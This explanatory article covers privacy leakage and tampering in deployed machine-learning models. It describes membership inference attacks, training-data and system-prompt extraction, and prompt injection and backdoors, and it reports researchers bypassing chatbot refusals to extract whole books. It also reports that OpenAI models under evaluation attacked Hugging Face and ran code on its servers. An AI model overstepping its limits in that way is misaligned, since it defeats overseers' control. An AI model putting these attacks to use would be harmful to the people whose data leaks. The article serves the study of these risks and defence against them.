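# Privacy leakage and malicious modification of deployed machine-learning models

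## What can go wrong with a model after it is released?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training on the examples sets a large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to new inputs. Banks use such models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, continues a text one small piece at a time.

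Once a model is in service, outsiders may learn things from it that nobody meant to disclose, such as a diagnosis from the training examples or a question that another user typed. They may also change the model so that it stops doing what its developer approved, while looking the same from outside. Security engineers classify the leaks as confidentiality failures and the changes as integrity failures.

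### The parts of a deployed model

A deployed model is a trained model in use, together with the software, settings and hardware that serve it. Suppose a patient types a question into a clinic's chatbot. The application puts the clinic's standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the question. The system prompt might tell the model to be brief and never to suggest a dose. A chat template adds markers that separate the instructions from the patient's words. The tokenizer then splits the text into short pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with a number, because the model works only on numbers.

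The numbers go to the inference server, the program that runs the model. The server has already loaded the model's weights into a graphics processor's memory from a checkpoint (the file or files that store them). It uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The server keeps intermediate results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. The clinic or its supplier often also keeps logs of the questions and answers.

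Nearly every part of a deployed system can hold private material, and an attacker can tamper with nearly every part. The weights may hold fragments of training records, the KV cache and logs hold traces of what users typed, and a system prompt can be a trade secret. Someone who edits the chat template changes the model's behaviour without changing the weights, so inspecting the weights will not reveal the edit. A loan-scoring model has no template or system prompt, but it has weights, a server, hardware and usually logs.

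### Leaks, tampering and hostile inputs

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks on models by what the attacker wants. A privacy compromise exposes restricted information, such as the training data, the weights or documents that the model consults. An integrity violation makes the system perform against its intended objectives. The vocabulary also lists attacks that make a system unavailable to others and, for models that generate text or images, attacks that get round the owner's restrictions on use.

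Their integrity category covers more than whether a model is still the approved one. It also includes attacks that only feed the model hostile inputs. An adversarial example is an input with small changes, often too small for a person to notice, that make the model give a wrong answer. In one well-known case, researchers got a vision system to read stop signs as speed-limit signs. Prompt injection is a similar attack that uses text. A language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so an attacker who can edit a web page can plant instructions for any model that reads it.

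In both cases, every file and setting is exactly what the developer approved, so a check of the files would rightly pass. The model behaves as before once the hostile input is removed. Tampering with the files or settings, by contrast, stays in place for the next user. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, requires both tampering and that input.

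A hostile prompt can still cause a leak. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a handful of fixed requests, such as one to repeat the whole conversation, recovered more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. One attack can also make another easier. Wang and Luan (2026) collect examples in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*. An attacker who slips bad records into the training data can make it easier to work out whether a given record was in that data (membership inference), and one who copies a model using its answers can then study the copy for private data. But in one experiment they describe, a backdoor made the model harder to copy.

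### What an attacker can reach

How much an attacker can do depends mostly on which parts they can access. Researchers call access "black-box" when someone can only query a model and "white-box" when they can read its weights. Vassilev and colleagues, however, reserve "white-box" for an attacker who also knows the training data, and would call one who has the weights but not the data "gray-box".

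| Access | Who might have it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any user of a chatbot or online service | Drawing out training text or the system prompt; membership inference from bare answers; imitating the model by training another on its answers |
| Queries with probabilities | Customers of a service that returns scores with its answers | More accurate membership inference, because the scores show how confident the model is; closer imitation with fewer queries |
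| Readable weights | Anyone, for an open-weight model; staff, hosts or thieves otherwise | Exact measurement of how well the model fits any record; unlimited queries that nobody observes; efficient search for hostile inputs; retraining a private copy |
| Shared hardware | Another customer on the same machine | Inferring the model's design, its weights or users' text from timing and memory use; in some cases, flipping stored bits |
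| Permission to write to files or settings | Staff, suppliers, file hosts, intruders | Installing a backdoor; swapping the weights; editing the system prompt or template; switching on extra logging |

An attacker with the access described in one row does not necessarily have the access described in another. A contractor who can edit a system prompt may never see the weights, and a neighbour on shared hardware may have no account with the service. An attacker can also move between rows. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers often copy a model so that they can carry out attacks that require knowledge of the weights. They also describe hostile text that researchers found using open-weight models and that then worked on closed ones.

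An attacker with physical access to the hardware has other ways to recover a model. The same survey cites work that recovered simple neural networks from the hardware's electromagnetic emissions, and other work that used Rowhammer to recover larger ones. Rowhammer is a technique that reads one row of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter their copy and offer it to others, but this does not affect copies already running elsewhere unless their operators install the altered version. To change the model output that a clinic's patients receive, for example, an attacker needs write access to the clinic's files or to a source from which the clinic will download new ones.

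Break-ins at sites that distribute models do happen. Hugging Face, a widely used website for sharing models, was attacked in July 2026, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own models, which it was evaluating at the time (Pearl, 2026, *Hugging Face Said Last Week It Was Attacked*). The models ran code on 41 of the site's production servers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). An intruder with that access could try to change model files, though the access alone doesn't mean that any were changed.

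### Hosted service and open-weight release

How a developer releases a model determines which row of the table the public starts from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the options from most closed to most open. Nobody outside the company can use the most closed models. Next come models that people can use through an app, models that other programs can query, and models that customers can retrain to a limited degree on the provider's machines. The most open options are open-weight models, followed by releases that include the training data and code.

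The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights, so it can watch for abuse, limit the rate of queries, close accounts and replace a faulty version for every user at once. Suppose researchers discover that a model outputs patients' telephone numbers. If the model is hosted, the provider can add a filter the same day and deploy a retrained version later. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected checkpoint, but the old one will still output the numbers wherever someone runs it.

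Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. A hosting site can take the model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person can find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call such releases "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them afterward. The company can also no longer see how people use the model, and its fixes reach only those who choose to install them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern partly because the risks spread irreversibly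 across borders. Altered copies are already common, and CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* counts thousands of versions on Hugging Face from which people have deliberately removed the safeguards.

Open-weight models have some privacy advantages over hosted ones. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' words to another company, and outsiders can examine the weights for faults. Users of a hosted service have to trust the provider with their text and usually can't directly check which model is answering. Hosting also doesn't guarantee that the weights stay private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it warned that data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would have the same access to the weights as someone who downloads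 an open-weight model, perhaps with none of the precautions that a developer takes before an intended release.

Because publishing a model's weights is irreversible, some developers delay it. Tse and colleagues describe the release of GLM-5.3, whose developer first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after safety evaluations. This gives the developer time to find leaks while a fix can still reach everyone, but it does not help with leaks found after the weights are published.

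### Why removing names does not make data anonymous

Developers often remove names from records before training on them or publishing them. Re-identification means linking these records to the people they describe. The classic demonstration, in Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), needed no machine learning. It used hospital records that US states collected and often sold or shared. The records contained no names or addresses, but many gave the patient's ZIP code, sex and date of birth. For twenty dollars, Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three facts next to each voter's name. Anyone who matches the two lists on those facts can attach names to diagnoses.

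The match works because few people share the same ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Cambridge had five ZIP codes, so two sexes and a hundred years of birth dates give 5 × 2 × 36,500 = 365,000 possible combinations for only 54,805 voters. If the voters were spread randomly across these combinations, about 86% of them would have a unique one.

Sweeney estimated from 1990 census tables that ZIP code, sex and full date of birth were likely to single out 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people. The share was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county. Golle repeated the exercise with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63% instead of 87%, a large correction that still leaves most Americans exposed. The people whose medical information Sweeney found in this way include William Weld, a former governor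 of Massachusetts, according to her project's website, *How unique am I?*

Sweeney distinguishes de-identified data, in which names and other direct identifiers have been removed or replaced, from anonymous data, which nobody can confidently link to a person. A quasi-identifier is a set of ordinary facts that together point to one person. How revealing a fact is depends on how many other people share it. In Chicago's ZIP code 60602, fewer than twelve residents were under 65, so knowing that a resident was born in 1954 nearly identified them.

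*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed why listing the dangerous fields and blurring them fails to protect records of what people watch, buy or read. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations, and assured contestants that it had removed all identifying information. Each entry still gave the film, the rating and the date.

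One method for singling out a person's record in a dataset of film ratings scores every record by how well it fits the few ratings an attacker already knows. Agreement on an obscure film counts for more than agreement on a hit. The method declares a match only if the best score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Eight ratings, two of which could be entirely wrong, with dates accurate to within 14 days, were enough to single out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. Without dates, six correct ratings out of eight for films outside the 500 most popular were enough for 84%.

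A short calculation shows why a few facts are enough to identify a person's record. Suppose any wrong record agrees with a randomly chosen fact about the target with probability below 1 − δ. It then agrees with all m such facts with probability below (1 − δ)^m, and the chance of any false match among N records is below N(1 − δ)^m. With N = 480,189 and δ = ½, 26 facts bring that chance below 1%. A dataset a thousand times larger would need only about ten more. This is the worst case, and far fewer facts suffice for real viewing histories because they are sparse, meaning each person has rated a tiny fraction of all films and most subscribers resemble nobody else closely.

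Deleting a fixed list of fields would not protect everyone, since any film could be the one that identifies somebody. Adding enough noise to hide people would also have ruined the data for the contest. Narayanan and Shmatikov found little sign that Netflix had tried this. They located the records of two acquaintances, and at most 1 of 306 ratings had been altered in one record and at most 5 of 229 in the other.

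### Counting right and wrong guesses

To name a person who is unique in a dataset, an attacker also needs a list that identifies that person, and may still guess wrong. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), a blog post, reports a later test by Sweeney's team on 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which publishes its participants' genetic data. About 579 of them had given their ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The team put names to 241, and the project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as correct.

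Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, here 97%. Recall is the share of all real cases that the attacker finds, here 40% (about 234 correct names out of 579 people). Judging the attack requires both figures, because an attacker can raise precision by guessing only when sure, or raise recall by making a guess for everyone.

Tests that sort records into "yes" and "no" need two further measures, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. For example, a test might check 1,000 medical records, 100 of which were in a model's training data, and flag 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. Its true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real cases that it flags, which is 80%. Its false-positive rate is the share of other cases that it wrongly flags, which is 90 in 900, or 10%. Its precision is 80 correct flags out of 170, or 47%, so slightly more than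 half of its flags are wrong.

Precision also falls as real cases become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 records had been in the training data, the same test would flag 8 of them and 99 of the rest, and its precision would fall to about 7%. An attacker who wants to be sure about one person therefore needs a very low false-positive rate, even if the test then misses most people. Narayanan and Shmatikov needed similar certainty when they compared the Netflix data with public ratings by a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database, because they had no way to confirm a match. They reported only two matches. The stronger one scored 28 standard deviations above the next-best candidate and the other scored 15 above, while for nearly all the remaining users the gap was no more than 2.

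## Can someone tell whether a person's record was used in training?

Releasing a model can reveal whose records it was trained on, even if the developer keeps the training data secret. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record queries the model to work out whether the developer trained on it. The attack reveals only whether the record was in the training data, but that can itself be sensitive. Suppose a hospital trains a model to set drug doses using only the records of patients with HIV. If an insurer has a man's age, weight and blood results and finds that his record was in the training data, it learns that he has HIV.

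Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) gave a similar warning about clinical records in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They distinguish membership inference, which concerns the extra risk people run by being in the training data, from broader inferences that no useful model can prevent. For example, a model that links visible traits to a genetic disease lets anyone draw conclusions about everybody with those traits, including people whose data the developer never had. Membership inference is a particular worry in medicine because small hospital cohorts often lead to models that memorise heavily, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026). Membership inference can also affect whether the law treats a model as personal data.

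### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

Researchers study the attack as a game. One side trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training record or a fresh record from the same source. The attacker queries the model and guesses which kind of record it is. In statistical terms, this is a test between two hypotheses, that the training data included the record and that it did not.

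The simplest attack uses the model's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For a model that sorts inputs into categories, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. A model that gives the right diagnosis a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 30% has a loss of 1.20. Training lowers the loss especially on the training records, so the attacker guesses that a record was used in training if its loss is below some threshold.

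The trouble is that records differ in difficulty. A textbook case of pneumonia has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while a baffling one may have a fairly high loss even if it did. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore judge each record against its own standard. Their likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, starts with the attacker training many reference models (also called shadow models) on similar data, half of them with the target record and half without. The attacker notes the probability p that each reference model gives to the correct answer and converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), because these values roughly follow a bell curve and the raw probabilities don't. The attacker then fits one normal distribution to the models that had the record, with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and another to the models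 that did not, with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². Finally, the attacker queries the real model, computes its φ, and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

Λ = N(φ; μ₁, σ₁²) ÷ N(φ; μ₀, σ₀²)

If Λ exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker guesses "member".

Suppose the real model gives the correct answer a probability of 97%, so φ is about 3.5. For an unusual record, the reference models might average 3 with the record and 1 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Then Λ is about 20, so this φ is about 20 times as likely if the developer trained on the record as if they didn't. For an easy record, the averages might be 3.6 and 3.4. The same 97% gives a Λ of 1, which is no evidence either way. A loss threshold would treat the two records identically.

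According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no test finds more true members at a given false-positive rate than one based on the exact likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, since it reduces each model to a single number and assumes those numbers follow bell curves. It also takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models for most of their experiments, which is feasible when a small image classifier takes six minutes to train. A version that needs less computation trains only models without the target records, and trains them ahead of time. Its true-positive rate was at most 20% lower at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes RMIA, an attack that needs fewer reference models because it also compares the target with many other records from the same population.

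### Why average accuracy misleads

Early membership inference attacks looked for individuals in medical datasets, before the idea was applied to machine learning. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) traces this research to 2008 work by Homer and colleagues. Shokri and colleagues extended the idea to models that they could only query. They introduced shadow models and used them to train a second classifier that recognised how a model responds to its own training records. Their targets included models they built on Google's and Amazon's commercial training services, which hid the learning algorithm from customers. On models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy on Texas hospital discharge records was over 70%. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*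 (2017) soon reported that a simple loss threshold came surprisingly close to this attack's accuracy.

Accuracy is an average over everyone, so although those figures suggest a serious leak, they don't show whether an attack can give a reliable answer about any one person. Carlini and colleagues tried the loss threshold on an image classifier and found that it was correct about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be training data, it was correct for only 48%. It was correct for all of the 1% with the highest loss. The attack could therefore show that an image had not been in the training data but could not reliably show that one had.

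Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, and the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone. They therefore measure an attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, LiRA found 8.4% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. At the same false-positive rate, their version of Shokri's attack found 0.3%, and the loss threshold found practically none. Yet the three attacks' average accuracies were all between 59% and 64%.

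Even at a false-positive rate this low, precision falls when members are rare, as it did in the earlier example of medical records. Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and someone tries it on 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 (1%) were in the training data. It flags 100 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 others, so a positive result is right about half the time. Researchers usually test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, and in such a test the same attack's positive results would be right 99% of the time.

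The odds that a flagged person is a member equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate, here 1/99 × 100. An attacker with good reason to suspect a particular person can therefore learn much more from a positive result than one who tests everyone in a city. Differential privacy hinders both attackers because it limits how far the true-positive rate can rise above the false-positive rate.

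### Test sets that gave the answer away

To test an attack on a language model, researchers need texts that were in the training data and comparable texts that were not. Developers rarely keep a matching sample out of the training data, so researchers have often had to put one together afterwards. Several attacks looked strong on such samples, with an AUC of around 0.8. The AUC is the chance that an attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text from the training data than to a randomly chosen one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

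Much of that success came from differences between the member and non-member samples. In a widely used test called WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built a classifier that only counts words and never queries a language model. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it found 94.7% of the members, while the best published attack found 43.2%. Checking the latest date mentioned in each text found 52.3%. An attack can therefore do well on WikiMIA by detecting how old a text is, even if the model leaks nothing.

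Das and colleagues beat the best reported attacks on all eight test sets they examined, including some whose designers had tried to avoid the problem. One group had compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March. The March papers were still about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or a formatting term from a conference with a March deadline.

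Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that removing duplicates can also make the training and held-out sets easier to tell apart. Suppose a rare document has two copies. If both are in the training set, the developer's deduplication removes one, but if both are in the held-out set and researchers check that set only against the training set, both remain. The two sets then differ slightly for reasons unrelated to the model. On some splits of this kind, a word-counting classifier distinguished them with an AUC of 0.86.

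Mismatched samples can raise or lower an attack's measured performance, so subtracting a fixed amount won't correct the old results. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on matched and deliberately mismatched samples, and the mismatch changed individual AUCs by as much as 0.42. On one collection of mathematical web pages, it raised the AUC of the loss-threshold attack by 0.29 and lowered that of a closely related attack by 0.31.

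### What fair tests find in language models

Wang and colleagues found a way to get matched samples from models whose developers publish the training data, its order and intermediate checkpoints. Texts that come before a given checkpoint are members for that checkpoint and later texts are non-members, and because the developer shuffles the data before training, the two groups are alike on average. They ran six published attacks on Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights, and none had an AUC distinguishable from guessing. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) likewise summarises earlier research as showing that the attacks did no better than chance once members and non-members came from the same distribution.

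That is true of ordinary web text seen about once, but Shi and colleagues found exceptions elsewhere. They tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, then confirmed that a word-counting classifier could not tell them apart. The two best attacks tied with an average AUC of only 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest tested, compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink it. This attack had an AUC of 0.99 against the largest model on a curated set of school mathematics problems. Mathematical discussions from web forums were no easier to detect than other text, so the subject alone doesn't explain the result.

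None of these attacks trains reference models from scratch, so they may have failed on web text only because they are weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by running LiRA at a scale few others could afford. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights on web text, and used 128 reference models for each main attack. They preferred LiRA to RMIA, which did better with 4 to 16 reference models but worse with more.

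LiRA clearly beat random guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained on the amount of text that a common rule recommends for its size, with each text used once. The AUC was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights, and only 0.553 for the largest model. For a model with 140 million weights, 713 of the attack's 1,000 most confident guesses were right. Random guessing would have got about 500 right, because half of the candidates were members. If only 1% had been members, about 2% of the guesses that passed the same cut-off would have been right. The attack was also unstable, because retraining the target model with its data in a different order could change the result for many individual texts.

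These results are good evidence that it is hard to tell whether an individual text was part of a huge web collection. They do not directly cover the largest commercial models. The developers of those models keep the training data secret, so outsiders cannot build a fair test.

### Which records are most exposed

Fine-tuning data is at much greater risk. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small and often private dataset, and often passing over it several times. The attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares the fine-tuned model with the original, so it doesn't require training any reference models. It uses only the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. At each one, it measures how much fine-tuning has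 raised or lowered the log-probability of the correct token. The score is the sum of the rises divided by the sum of the falls. A high score suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data, because training on a text raises the probability of its tokens even where they don't become the top prediction.

The attack was tested on GPT-2, a small language model, after it was fine-tuned on encyclopedia text. It identified 66.3% of the records used for fine-tuning at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 14.0% at a rate of 0.1%. If 1% of candidate records had been used, a positive result would be right about 40% of the time at the 1% false-positive rate and 59% of the time at the 0.1% rate. The attacker needs the probability of every token and a copy of the original model. Anyone can get both when a company fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes the result.

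The fine-tuning method greatly affects how many members the attack can find. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. On news articles, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 82.6% of members when Ilić and colleagues updated all of GPT-2's weights and 1.5% when they used LoRA. For Llama-2, a model with 7 billion weights, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%, so LoRA reduced the exposure but did not remove it.

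Repeated training on the same records raises the risk even when the total amount of training stays the same. Hayes and colleagues trained one model once on a full dataset and another twice on half of it, and the attack's AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second. Over ten passes, the AUC against a larger model rose from 0.573 to 0.797, although at the lowest false-positive rates the later passes sometimes made the attack less successful. Texts used late in training were more exposed than earlier ones, and longer texts were often more exposed too. Repetition isn't the only factor. In the data Shi and colleagues examined, web pages that appeared nine times were harder to detect than worked mathematics solutions that appeared 1.5 times on average.

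Outliers are the other exposed group. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to a training set of 50,000 and measured how far apart the two LiRA distributions were for each. The gap was widest for deliberately mislabeled images, since a model is unlikely to predict the wrong label it was given for an image unless it trained on that image. By the same logic, a patient with a rare combination of symptoms is easier to detect than one whose record resembles thousands of others.

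### Overfitting as an explanation

A model overfits when it learns details of its training records that don't hold for new ones. The usual sign is a gap between its accuracy on training data and on new data. Shokri and colleagues linked this gap to the success of their attack, but Carlini and colleagues later found one model 100 times as vulnerable as another with an identical gap. In their experiments, more accurate models also tended to be more vulnerable, which would mean a trade-off between privacy and quality.

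Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, revisited the question by using LiRA on more than 1,000 image models with the same design and training images. The generalization gap predicted vulnerability better than accuracy did, but models with the same gap still differed in vulnerability by up to ten times. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the larger differences in the earlier work arose because those models trained on different images, some of which were easier to detect. In one comparison, training on randomly cropped, flipped and otherwise altered copies of the images reduced the share of members that the attack found from 19.56% to 0.18%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and raised accuracy on new images from 77% to 89%. Better training can therefore improve both privacy and accuracy, at least for these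 image models.

The gap is an average, so it can be small while a few records remain easy to detect. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) looked at which records attackers could still identify in models that were not overfitted. These records were often outliers within their category, such as noisy or hard-to-classify images. A hospital that checks only the gap could overlook the risk to patients with the most unusual records.

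## Can training data be recovered from a model?

Membership inference only helps someone who already has the record. In training-data extraction, the attacker starts without the record and gets the model to output passages or images from its training data. Extraction works because of memorisation, which means that the model's weights store specific training examples as well as general patterns. If a language model learns a passage well enough to predict every token in turn, it can write out the whole passage.

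Models don't store most of their training text in this way, but the total amount stored can still be large. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted nearly a gigabyte of training text from GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion weights (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). The model fits into a few gigabytes, so they estimated that exact copies of training text take up about 10% of its capacity.

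### What makes a passage easy to recover

Nasr and colleagues found that passages with many duplicates in the training data were easier to recover, and that more text could be recovered from models trained on the same data several times. This is one reason developers remove duplicates before training.

Larger models also memorise more, but size isn't the only factor. Nasr and colleagues compared two of Meta's LLaMA models, one with about nine times as many weights as the other. Long exact copies of web text made up 0.79% of the larger model's output and 0.29% of the smaller model's. Yet the figure was 0.12% for Falcon, which has 40 billion weights, and 0.52% for Mistral, which has 7 billion. Models that train for longer tend to memorise more, and some of the difference may depend on how closely the web text used for checking resembles each model's training data.

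Prompt length affects how much memorised text a model reproduces. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary training text, "Alice's ID is 123 456 789". Given only the first three words, a model might continue with zeros, but with the same weights it might correctly add 89 if given everything up to the 7. An attacker using the longer prompt would already know most of the number.

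### Extractable and discoverable text

Researchers measure memorisation in two ways. Text is extractable if an attacker without access to the training data can write a prompt that makes the model output it. Text is discoverable if the model outputs it when given the words that come before it in the training data. Discoverable text is much easier for a developer to measure, but an outsider could obtain only the extractable text.

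The first large demonstration came in 2021, when Carlini and another group of researchers attacked GPT-2. They prompted it with short snippets from the web and searched Google by hand for its output. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) reports that they confirmed about 600 memorised passages, which included names, phone numbers and email addresses. That was about 0.00001% of the training data. Later tests for discoverable text gave models about 50 tokens of the original and found that many could complete roughly 1% of their training data.

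The gap may have been so large because attackers without the training data rarely succeed, or because they succeed often and nobody can check enough of the output to notice. Nasr and colleagues found that the second explanation was mostly right. They took nine models whose training data is public, prompted them with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, and generated a billion tokens from each. They used a program to find every run of at least 50 tokens in the output that exactly matched the training data. They chose 50 because news articles written after the training data was collected shared no run of more than 25 tokens with it, apart from quotations. Each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences from its training data.

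The completion test and random prompting recover overlapping but different sets of passages. In one sample of 16,647 passages, GPT-J completed 5,010 when given the preceding words. Random prompting had produced only 1,799 of those, or 36%, even after several hundred billion tokens of output. It had also produced 618 passages that the completion test missed. A developer who runs only the completion test will therefore find most, but not all, of the passages known to be recoverable.

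### Extraction from commercial chatbots

A chatbot is harder to attack because its developer has trained it further to answer in conversation and decline some requests, a process called alignment, so it no longer simply continues whatever text it receives. When Nasr and colleagues used ordinary prompts on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model that then powered OpenAI's ChatGPT, only 0.02% of the output tokens belonged to long copied passages. By that measure, it looked safer than any other model they tested.

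They then found an unusual kind of prompt that made the model abandon its conversational style and output training text about 150 times as often as it normally did. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers had to establish that the output was copied and not invented. They combined four public collections of training text, mostly from the web, into 9 terabytes and indexed them for fast searching. An exact match of 50 tokens in a row is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The method misses anything outside the combined collection. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150 on the web, compared with 70 in their collection.

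The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays, and looked up each detail in the collection. They found memorised personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal details, 85.8% contained real ones. The 16.9% figure covers only outputs produced under attack, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT revealed such details in normal use.

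A completion test would have missed nearly all of this memorised text. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave the chatbot all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed 3.5% of them correctly, while a related OpenAI model with no conversational training completed 75%. Alignment had made the text harder to extract without removing it from the weights.

The 2023 attack on ChatGPT did not work on any other commercial model the researchers tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. In *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, they explain that a company can easily block one kind of prompt, but the model still contains the memorised text, which another attack could extract. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) later reported recovering thousands of training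 examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models with two attacks that undo alignment.

### Whole books from four commercial models

The passages from ChatGPT were mostly short. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover entire books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards.

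A long output rarely matches a book word for word, so Ahmed and colleagues defined a measure called near-verbatim recall. A program finds runs of words that the output and the book share, in the same order. It joins runs separated by gaps of one or two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins what is left across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything under 100 words. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words that remain, divided by the number of words in the book. The 100-word minimum excludes stock phrases and retellings of the plot in new words.

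The best results for the first *Harry Potter* book were as follows.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures don't rank the models by risk, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each and reported the most successful runs. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter, and even 4.0% of this book is about 3,200 words. Most attempts across the 13 books they tried recovered 10% or less, but those on Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered at least 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright in the United States. As a check, the researchers also tried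 a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have been trained on it, and none could continue it.

All four models have since been superseded, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application by the end of November 2025. The percentages therefore describe past products, but they show that safeguards in use in 2025 could fail to stop a model from reproducing a whole book.

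### Is the recovered text already public?

If models mainly memorise famous or much-copied text, extraction might matter a great deal for copyright but very little for privacy. *Harry Potter*, for example, is available in libraries, and passages from it appear all over the web. The book experiments give this view some support. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was already known to have memorised heavily, and none of the four models could continue *The Duchess War*, a much less famous romance novel from 2012.

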